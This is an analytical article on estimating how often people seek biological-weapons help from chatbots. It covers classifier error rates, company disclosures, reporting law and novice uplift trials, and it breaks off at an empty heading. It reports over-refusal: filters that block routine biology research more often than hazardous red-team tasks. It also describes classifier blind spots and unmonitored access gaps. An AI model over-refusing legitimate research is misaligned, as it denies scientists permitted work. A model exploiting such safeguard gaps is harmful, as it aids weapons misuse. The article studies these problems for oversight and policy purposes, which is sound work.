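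Anthropic's newer system works in two stages. The first is a check on the model's internal activity that takes little compute, runs on every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The first stage sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. At this rate, our 100 million conversations would produce about 50,000 flags. If the system still caught 95 of the 100 harmful conversations, about one flag in 530 would be correct.

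A flag rate also depends partly on where a company sets its classifier's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Those systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Claude's traffic. The engineers could have doubled or halved these rates by moving the threshold. A company whose flag rate falls from one year to the next may have seen less misuse, improved its classifier, or moved the threshold.

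### Tests built around biology

General traffic contains little advanced biology, so these averages can hide poor performance on it. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why models refuse to help with so much routine research. Its routine tasks often contained alarming words such as "pathogen". The hazardous ones, called red-team tasks, were written as if by an attacker or a careless user, with the danger hidden in an attached data file.

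Across three runs of every task, the 16 combinations of model and software refused 1% to 62% of the red-team tasks and 7% to 74% of the routine ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Systems that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the wording of a request triggered refusals more than its biology did. Most refusals came from filters that blocked the request before the model reasoned about it. GPT-5.5, for example, refused 40% of routine tasks at the filter and 4% afterwards.

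This is worse for counting misuse than a high false-positive rate. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its errors grow rapidly as that divisor shrinks. When a system flags harmful and harmless items equally often, the divisor is zero and the flags contain no information about the true share. When it flags harmless items more often than harmful ones, the divisor is negative, and more flags would point to less misuse.

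The bottom line is close to zero for some classifiers that anyone can download. LatchBio, a biology software company involved in the benchmark, tested six of them on 33 of the red-team tasks and 40 of the routine ones. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, the best performer, Llama Guard 4, caught 76% of the threats and refused 55% of the legitimate work, so its bottom line is 0.21 (0.76 minus 0.55). Nemotron caught 9% and refused 12%, so its bottom line is slightly negative. Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons. Across repeated runs, it applied that label three times to threats and 34 times to legitimate research on subjects such as vaccines, malaria and influenza, so a company's count of those labels would have been mostly false alarms.

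These tests are deliberately difficult, so they do not give error rates for everyday traffic. They use the kinds of routine task most likely to trigger a filter and the kinds of red-team task least likely to. Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal system might reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, their results undermine the assumption that a filter with a low overall error rate is accurate about advanced biology.

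Shorter, more direct questions give a more favourable picture of some models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, with 542 questions that specialists wrote by hand. A model should refuse 398 of them when the user is a member of the public. Of those, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 legitimate research that someone could misuse. The other 144 are harmless, though many are borderline. The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times.

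Correct refusals ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. The harmless questions it refused were mainly borderline, so its false-positive rate for ordinary biology is probably much lower than 23.7%. In a later comparison of 13 models on the 398 risky questions, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the second-place model scored 64.6%, so even a relatively strict model can answer about a third of them.

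Marshall and colleagues also found that mistakes cluster by subject. One topic, which they left unnamed for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the risky questions that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. A company that used refusals to count risky questions would record almost nothing on that topic, however often people asked about it. Adjusting the count for the classifier's average sensitivity wouldn't fix this, because its sensitivity to that topic may be close to zero.

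The error rates also change quickly. When the researchers repeated the test on four models after a few weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct refusals had risen by 28 percentage points, GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15, Grok 4.20's had fallen by 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's had held steady. An error rate measured in May may therefore be badly out of date by July. Outsiders also have little to check companies' own figures against. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested 19 models on biology questions, notes that developers' claims of fewer false refusals in science have no shared evidence base.

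### People and conversations missing from the logs

Even a perfect classifier can count only the conversations a company has stored. Some business customers use services under which the provider does not keep their messages, so any count of harmful conversations is too low. The effect on the share is less clear. If the missing customers include many laboratories, the logs will understate the share of biosecurity-relevant questions. But they may overstate the share of users with harmful aims, because such people are probably rarer in established laboratories than in the general public.

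Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and no AI company has a record of those conversations. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones in capability, and each of those that Marshall and colleagues tested refused fewer than half of the risky questions. Someone with a harmful aim has a reason to prefer a private model. A count from one company's logs is therefore likely to be too low for AI users as a whole, even if it is accurate for that company.

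Shared and resold accounts can bias a count in either direction. If ten people use one account and one of them asks about weapons, the company sees one account out of one, which overstates the true share of one person in ten. If three of the ten ask, the company still sees one account, so it undercounts the people who asked. When one person holds several accounts, the company may count that person several times.

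The count is also too low because it misses some harmful projects made up of ordinary questions, and most harmful projects may be of this kind. Wintermute and colleagues expect that harmful use would take many exchanges, alternating with results from a physical laboratory, and would be unlikely to come from a single prompt. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time will miss some of these projects even if it judges every exchange correctly.

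Finally, some people never ask because they expect the model to refuse or the company to report them. Leaving them out makes the count too low as a forecast of what would happen without safeguards, even if it is an accurate count of actual requests. If a company found only 100 harmful conversations in 100 million and therefore removed its classifiers, the next 100 million might contain many more.

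## What have AI companies published, and what is each number a fraction of?

One published count comes from traffic without working safeguards, although the users were contractors, not customers. Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, where it assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the figures.

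### Fifty thousand contractors without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers, and use the ratings in training. Anthropic found many of its contractors for this work through outside vendors. It first released models with classifiers to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on the contractors' conversations until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access without the classifiers, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

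The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so the conversations never reached the people and systems that normally look for misuse. If Anthropic had used its ordinary monitoring to count harmful biology requests during those eleven months, the count would have missed any from the contractors.

After finding the gap, Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts. A model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message a person sent and marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Most of them had an innocent explanation.

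| Where the transcripts came from | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, working on the same system | 757 |
| Red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

About 95% of the flags therefore came from Anthropic staff or from red-teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous questions. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

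Dividing 62 by 133 million gives about one in 2.1 million, but the 62 are transcripts and the 133 million are exchanges, and a transcript can contain many exchanges. If transcripts averaged five exchanges each, there were about 27 million transcripts and the share is one in 430,000. If they averaged ten, the share is one in 215,000.

The share of people depends on how many contractors wrote the 62 transcripts. If 62 different contractors wrote them, the share is 0.12% of the 50,000, or about one in 800. If one contractor wrote them all, it is 0.002%. Someone could quote one in 2.1 million to reassure the public or one in 800 to alarm it, and both figures would describe the same 62 transcripts. None of the transcripts turned out to be clear misuse.

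Neither fraction can be applied to the public. Some contractors were paid to write harmful requests, which raises the number of flags. The rest were doing assigned tasks for their employer, which probably lowers it, since few people would research a weapon on their employer's system. It would therefore be meaningless to multiply 0.12% by a billion chatbot users and get 1.2 million people.

The finding of no clear misuse is more informative, because 50,000 people had access for up to eleven months without the classifiers. But staff read only transcripts that the model had marked, so their review can't show how many harmful ones the model missed. They also read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that someone with harmful aims could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. That person's transcripts would have been among the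 378. If 35 of those had been real misuse, a random 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. There is no sign that any were real misuse, but a paid red-teamer and a real attacker may type the same words, so even a careful reader could struggle to tell them apart.

The discovery also led Anthropic to revise an earlier risk rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first in the series, came out in February while the gap was still open. It gave a rating of "very low but not negligible" to the risk that people with limited resources might use Claude to obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon. It listed real-time classifiers and later monitoring among the protections. The Next Web reports that the company now rates the February risk as low, one step higher, because the first report did not account for the contractor platforms. The rating describes what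 could have happened, so it can rise even when a search finds no actual misuse.

Anthropic also said the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors got unauthorised access to several models, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They could use Mythos Preview without the biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic's own monitoring did not detect the access, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

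### Thirty-five research efforts in 30 days

A month later Anthropic published a second number, this time about Claude users outside the company. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which contains the five case studies on biological research that Anthropic could not classify as benign or malicious, also mentions a wider search. Staff examined 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

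The 35 are all the research efforts that the search found in a month, including the harmless ones. Anthropic does not specify how many make up the "some" that might worry a government. If it was five, that would be 14% of the research efforts linked to these institutions. We still couldn't work out what share of Claude's users were doing such work, because Anthropic chose the institutions before it started counting.

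Multiplying the one-month count of 35 by 12 to get 420 efforts a year would count many projects more than once, because research projects often last longer than a month.

A "research effort" in the case studies does not always correspond to one person or one account. The first case involved a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions, and one grant application proposed research on altered forms of the chikungunya virus. In the second, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers kept this work off Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones had given limited help. In the third, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a whole grant application on how poxviruses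 evade the immune system. The fourth and fifth involved state-supported research on venoms and toxins, which the scientists presented largely as a search for medicines.

The reseller in the third case ran one account for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In the first case, Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. Each new account the operator registered would add to a count of banned accounts without increasing the number of scientists.

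A count of classifier flags would have been little better. In the third case the classifiers did not block the request, and in the last two the work went ahead mostly unhindered. Anthropic says this was intended, because its classifier aims to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. So three of the five cases Anthropic chose to publish would have added little or nothing to its figures for blocked requests.

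Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical. It presents them as evidence that state-linked institutions use Claude for dual-use research, and says they are not evidence that Claude is currently contributing to an imminent biological threat.

The headlines were blunter. The New York Times wrote that Anthropic had blocked "possible efforts to build biological weapons", and Tom's Guide wrote of "possible bioweapon research". The word "possible" keeps some of the uncertainty, but "blocked" is less accurate. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in several cases only after Claude had done much of what the researchers wanted.

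### "Hundreds" of ChatGPT users

The Wall Street Journal got its count of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons mostly from current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI did not publish the count as a statistic, whereas Anthropic published its two numbers. The count also has no denominator, so readers have to supply one.

Antena 3's *WSJ*, a detailed Romanian summary of the investigation, reports that ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day. We can calculate at least three different shares if we assume that "hundreds" means 500 people, that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, and that the count covers a year.

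| What the 500 are compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| One week's users | 1 in 2 million |
| One week's users, if each of the 500 asked in only one week and they were spread evenly over the year | about 1 in 100 million |
| A year's requests, if each of the 500 sent one | about 1 in 1.8 billion |

The first row is wrong because it compares a year's askers with a week's users, though it is the calculation most people would make. The second corrects this by comparing a typical week's askers, about ten, with a week's users. The third is a share of requests, so it can't be compared with the other two. Even if the 500 is correct, the largest result is about 900 times the smallest.

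Even the second row isn't a true rate. It depends on guesses about the period and the number of people, and it assumes that OpenAI noticed everyone who asked. Pearl describes the users as "detected or otherwise known" to have asked, so the count depends on how hard OpenAI was looking. More people may have asked than it includes.

It isn't a minimum for biological weapons either, because most of the questions concerned poisons. A plan to poison a relative is a matter for the police but does not threaten an epidemic. In one such case, reported by Antena 3, a user asked how to make ricin, a plant toxin, and later wrote that they intended to kill their parents. International treaties also ban ricin as a weapon, so this user's questions could reasonably be counted under either poisons or biological weapons.

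Others may have had no harmful aim. People also asked Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok similar questions. According to Antena 3, people familiar with those conversations could not tell whether they were real attempts or tests of what the chatbot would say. Pearl reads the Journal as strongly implying that the ChatGPT conversations were real-world use, not company exercises, but real-world users include curious teenagers and journalists testing the safeguards.

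The Journal's sources also said such questions were becoming more common, which is hard to confirm from a count like this. If a service grows from 700 million weekly users to a billion, the number of people asking about weapons will rise by over 40% even if their share stays the same. Closer monitoring would raise the count further. The Decoder writes that OpenAI internally classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it might help people with limited education to create biological hazards. It also reports that employees kept finding problematic answers after the model's release. So the count starts at about the time a more capable model arrived and staff had a particular reason to look for these conversations.

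The story changed as other outlets retold it. The Decoder reported that hundreds of people asked and some received step-by-step guides. In Ukraine, Главком's headline, *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* ("ChatGPT gave instructions for creating bioweapons to hundreds of users"), implies that everyone who asked got an answer. In South Korea, 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다*, refers to hundreds of inquiries, although one user can make many. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, includes the story in its public database of AI incidents as *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), with a summary that is labelled as AI-generated and gives no count.

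OpenAI did not dispute the count in any of these accounts. Its spokesperson told the Journal that the company trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or plans that could harm people, tests every model before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds a statement from OpenAI that its safety measures have become "significantly stronger". Google told the Journal that its safety team includes scientists who specialise in biological weapons, and that it tests its models in internal exercises. These replies describe procedures, but they don't show how many people ask, how many requests the models refuse or how many accounts the companies close.

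### How companies report other rare problems

Companies have been more precise about other sensitive subjects. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indications of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

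Each of these figures has a population, a period and a unit. OpenAI also gave shares of messages, which can be combined with the shares of users to estimate how many such messages each affected user sends. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues' figures imply an average of about 26 messages per user per week in July 2025. At that rate, a million users would send 26 million messages a week, of which about 2,600 would show these signs. Those messages would come from 700 people, or roughly four messages each. Because the shares are rounded, the real average could be anywhere from about two to six. Wybitul's 0.85% of conversations could come from almost any number of people. Having the shares of both users and messages for pathogen questions would largely settle how many.

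OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures significantly. This problem would be worse for biological weapons. If one user in a million asked for help with such a weapon, that would be 1/700 of the share OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. People in distress also often describe their distress openly, while someone planning an attack has a strong reason to hide the plan.

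Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a comparable study of conversations in which Claude might weaken a person's own judgement, which it calls disempowerment. A model rated about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week on a severity scale. Roughly one in 1,300 showed a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality, and milder cases were much more common. A similar scale would suit biology, where a single total counts both a question about how a virus enters a cell and a request for help spreading one. The study measured potential and did not establish how many users were harmed, and a biology figure would have the same limitation.

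The most regular counts are of child sexual abuse material. Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of reports it sends to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material. It sent 15,079 between January and June 2026. There is no total to compare this number with, but readers can follow it over time because each count covers six months.

This count is also more reliable than a biology count could be. In 84% of the reports, software matched an uploaded file to the digital fingerprint of an image that investigators already knew about, a method that makes very few mistakes. Another 13% came from a classifier that looks for new material. Nobody has a list of known biological weapons questions to match against, so nearly every case in a biology count would have to come from a classifier or a human reader.

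### What companies have to report by law

Anthropic's child safety figures exist largely because US federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they learn of it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law does not generally require AI companies to tell the authorities about requests related to biological weapons, so each company sets its own rule. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It banned the users in the Journal's article without notifying anyone. According to Antena 3, those users included the person who had written about killing their parents.

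Some laws require companies to report AI incidents, but they concern harm that has occurred or serious failures of control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger. For biology, the main trigger is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a category that includes a model's expert-level help with a biological weapon. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, which will give the public a useful count of incidents but not of users.

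The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as death or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Under either law, a company has no incident to report if a user asks for help with a biological weapon, is refused and loses their account. There may be no incident to report even if the model answers, provided nothing further happens. A company could therefore comply with both laws without ever disclosing how many people had asked.

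CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a bill that would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would have developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities as well as safety incidents within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. But a dangerous capability is a property of the model, so the bill would not necessarily produce a count of users.

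Lawmakers could instead require companies to report every user who asks about biological weapons. Antena 3 notes that concerns about privacy and the effect on the industry have so far kept reporting largely voluntary. Also, if companies had to report every flag, most of the names they sent to the police would belong to students and scientists, given the error rates of current classifiers. Legally requiring companies to publish a statistic would avoid that problem, since they would not have to identify anyone.

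For now, most of what the public knows is what companies choose to disclose. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for revealing things in August that it did not have to, some of them alarming, assuming it has not silently left out the worst. Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare, because a company that investigates its users and publishes what it finds will appear to have more misuse than one that does neither.

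### What a usable figure would have to state

The problems with the published numbers suggest what a better one would need to include.

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| What counts as a case, with examples that fall just inside and just outside the definition | Questions about poisoning one person and about starting an epidemic end up in the same total |
| One unit for both the count and the total | The same 62 transcripts become 1 in 2.1 million or 1 in 800 |
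| How the company chose the population | Readers take 35 efforts from selected institutions for a finding about all users |
| One period for both the count and the total | Readers divide a year's askers by a week's users |
| Which products and customers the figure covers | Traffic that nobody logged counts as harmless |
| How the company found the cases, and what share it expects to have missed | Experts' projects that no classifier blocks go uncounted |
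| How many cases a person confirmed | 1,197 flags pass for 1,197 attempts |
| Whether safeguards were on, and how often the model answered | "Hundreds asked" becomes "hundreds received instructions" |
| The margin of error | Readers take a difference between two years for a trend |

All of this fits in a short paragraph, as in this invented example: "In the first half of 2027, an estimated 0.002% (95% interval 0.001% to 0.004%) of the 900 million accounts active on our consumer plans asked for help with making, obtaining or spreading a biological weapon. Experts read the records of 500,000 accounts chosen at random and found ten cases. They recognised nine out of ten planted examples in a test. Safeguards were on throughout, and the model gave a substantive answer in two of the ten cases. The figure excludes business customers, deleted conversations and questions about poisons."

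From this, a reader could calculate that the company had about 18,000 such accounts, with a plausible range of 9,000 to 36,000, and slightly more after allowing for the cases that experts failed to recognise. The reader would not know how many of the account holders meant harm or learned anything useful. But companies that published such paragraphs could compare their figures with each other's and with their own from other years.

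Reading half a million accounts would be expensive, but the company could reduce the work by sampling risky-looking accounts more heavily, as social media platforms do with posts. If the true share were one in 100 million, even this sampling would probably find nothing, and the company would have to publish an upper limit instead of an estimate.

Companies might also worry that such a paragraph would help attackers. An overall miss rate would be of little use to an attacker, but a list of the topics that a classifier misses would be a guide to getting past it. A company could publish the rate and show the list only to outside researchers it trusts. Anthropic has already piloted a form of outside access for other questions, with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models (*Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"*,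 2026). In a similar arrangement for biology, outside specialists could label a sample of conversations without seeing the company's labels, then publish how often the two sets of labels matched.

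## Which users could gain from a model's help?

Whether a model's help lets someone do something they couldn't before depends on what they already know, which step they are stuck on, and whether they have a laboratory and materials.

Suppose a project requires someone to write a workable plan and then carry it out in a laboratory. Suppose also that a novice has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan and, if they have one, a 5% chance of carrying it out, so their overall chance is 1%. If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 80% but doesn't help with the laboratory work, the overall chance rises to 4%. Someone without a laboratory would still have no chance, even with the same plan from the same model. A virologist who could have written the plan anyway would gain little from it, but might gain a lot from advice on why an experiment keeps failing.

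For this reason *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovering from failure. According to the review, people working alone gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, but their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can do more with the same help because they pool skills and equipment.

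### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial so far to test novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Everyone had safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work, and they had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers.

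The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

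The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents' forecasts of 12% without models and 27% with them were lower than the planned rates but still far too high. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

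Results for individual tasks were somewhat better for the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group got that far.

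The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that having a language model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true figure was above 1. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because it was post hoc, meaning that they had not committed to it before the trial. But it is still the best available estimate of how a mid-2025 model affected a novice's success in the lab, and it makes a very large effect unlikely.

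An earlier pilot was much too small to show whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, all with no laboratory experience, to make bacteria produce a human protein. Five used ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the others. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT had finished, compared with three without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the difference between the groups.

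### Novices at a computer

Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. The study had 57 novices work through eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest set. Some problems were multiple-choice questions and others required programming. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

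The novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so the uplift ratio U is roughly 3.5, though they still got more than four in five answers wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is a ratio of odds.

Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. On a virology test, the novices averaged 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The comparison may favor the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%, which means many novices had access to better answers than they submitted.

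In one set of virology problems, the models gave no measurable advantage. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the published paper the problems were based on. An omitted instruction and some refusals by the models also affected this set. If their explanation is right, models helped novices elsewhere partly by helping them find the right source, and a novice who already has the source would gain less.

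The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar figure for written plans. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus when they had a model as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. UK AISI reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that laboratory work has since confirmed that protocols written by models can be carried out. This is evidence about the quality of the plans, but a novice may still be unable to follow a good one.

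Older trials found little or no benefit from using a model. In 2024, RAND, a US research organisation, compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without a language model and found no significant difference, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI's study that year, with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, found small gains from GPT-4 that were not statistically significant either.

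By 2025 Anthropic had measured uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the more capable Claude Opus 4 in its own trial. The gap between the two models suggests that capability matters. Results across studies do not reliably show a rising trend, however, because the tasks and scoring changed from study to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift estimates from such different designs.

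### Why the laboratory results are smaller

Participants in both the large laboratory trial and the computer-based one could use models of about the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gap between the two trials' results therefore can't be due to one of them using newer models.

Some of the gap must come from manual skill. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they were healthy, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The model group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

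Novices also struggle to notice when a model is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. People using them placed their first orders sooner than the internet group, but the two groups ordered the correct materials at similar rates. In an early version of the Los Alamos study's set-up, ChatGPT told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. A novice may spend days on mistakes like these, which a trained biologist would recognise quickly.

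The participants may have used the models badly. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. One of the people who ran the trial suggests in a METR post (2026) that such trials may understate what models can do in the real world, because people take time to learn to use them and other companies take months to build tools around them. The same person says the result still points to a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from test scores.

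The trial was easier than real life in other ways. It gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Someone working alone at home would have to manage all of this themselves, and the trial did not test whether a model helps with it.

All of this laboratory evidence is old by the field's standards. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 joined the trial only in its last weeks, and neither laboratory trial included a model from 2026. Newer models may make fewer errors with DNA sequences, which would remove one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues identified. It is unknown whether that would help many more novices complete the core sequence.

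### From an average effect to a share of people

A trial reports an average difference between two groups, and people often read it as the share of people the model helped. The two can be very different. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task without a model and 15% with one. It could be that the model enabled 5% of people to succeed and made no difference to anyone else. Or it could have enabled 10% and hindered 5% who would otherwise have succeeded, perhaps by giving them confident bad advice. The trial result would be the same:

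rise in success rate = share who succeed only with the model − share who succeed only without it

| | Succeed either way | Only with the model | Only without it | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody hindered | 10% | 5% | 0% | 85% |
| Some people hindered | 5% | 10% | 5% | 80% |
| As many as possible helped | 0% | 15% | 10% | 75% |

We can work out the same limits for real trials. In the cell-growing task, the success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher with models. The share of people who succeeded because of the models could therefore be from 13.5% to 44.7%, and the share who failed because of them from zero to 31.2%. For the core sequence, where the model group did slightly worse, up to 5.2% of people could still have finished only because they had a model. These ranges take the observed rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

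The table also assumes that each person is certain to succeed or certain to fail. If success depends partly on luck, a model could instead raise everyone's chance from 10% to 15%. The share of people the model helped could then equally be given as 100%, because everyone's chance rose, or as 5%, because the expected success rate rose by 5 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term for such trials because the word does not specify which quantity researchers are estimating.

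An average can also mislead when one participant scores far above the rest. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which 20 novices were asked to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either a pre-release version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, an existing model. One participant using Kimi K3 scored 56, which was about 85% of that group's combined score. If the group had ten members, its average was about 6.6, but the other nine averaged about 1. The trial was too small to support the report's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. It also compared the two models with each other, which can't show how much either helps beyond internet access alone.

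To see who gained, researchers would ideally have the same person attempt the same task with and without a model, but people learn from the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues made a partial version of this comparison, in which ten of their participants alternated between working with and without models on different questions. With many more people, this design could show how widely the gains were spread, at least for written questions.

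Trial volunteers also differ from the people who use chatbots. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences or related fields. All were free for four hours a day for eight weeks, and the researchers paid them by the hour. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models. Romero-Severson and colleagues think that recruiting a truly representative group for this kind of study is probably impossible.

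Researchers sometimes correct for an unusual sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. To do that here, they would need to know which characteristics affect how much a person benefits from a model's help. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior biology experience, reasoning ability or experience with language models made a difference in the cell-growing task, and found no clear sign that they did. But the trial was too small to rule out an effect, and it included no trained biologists.

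### What trained scientists gain

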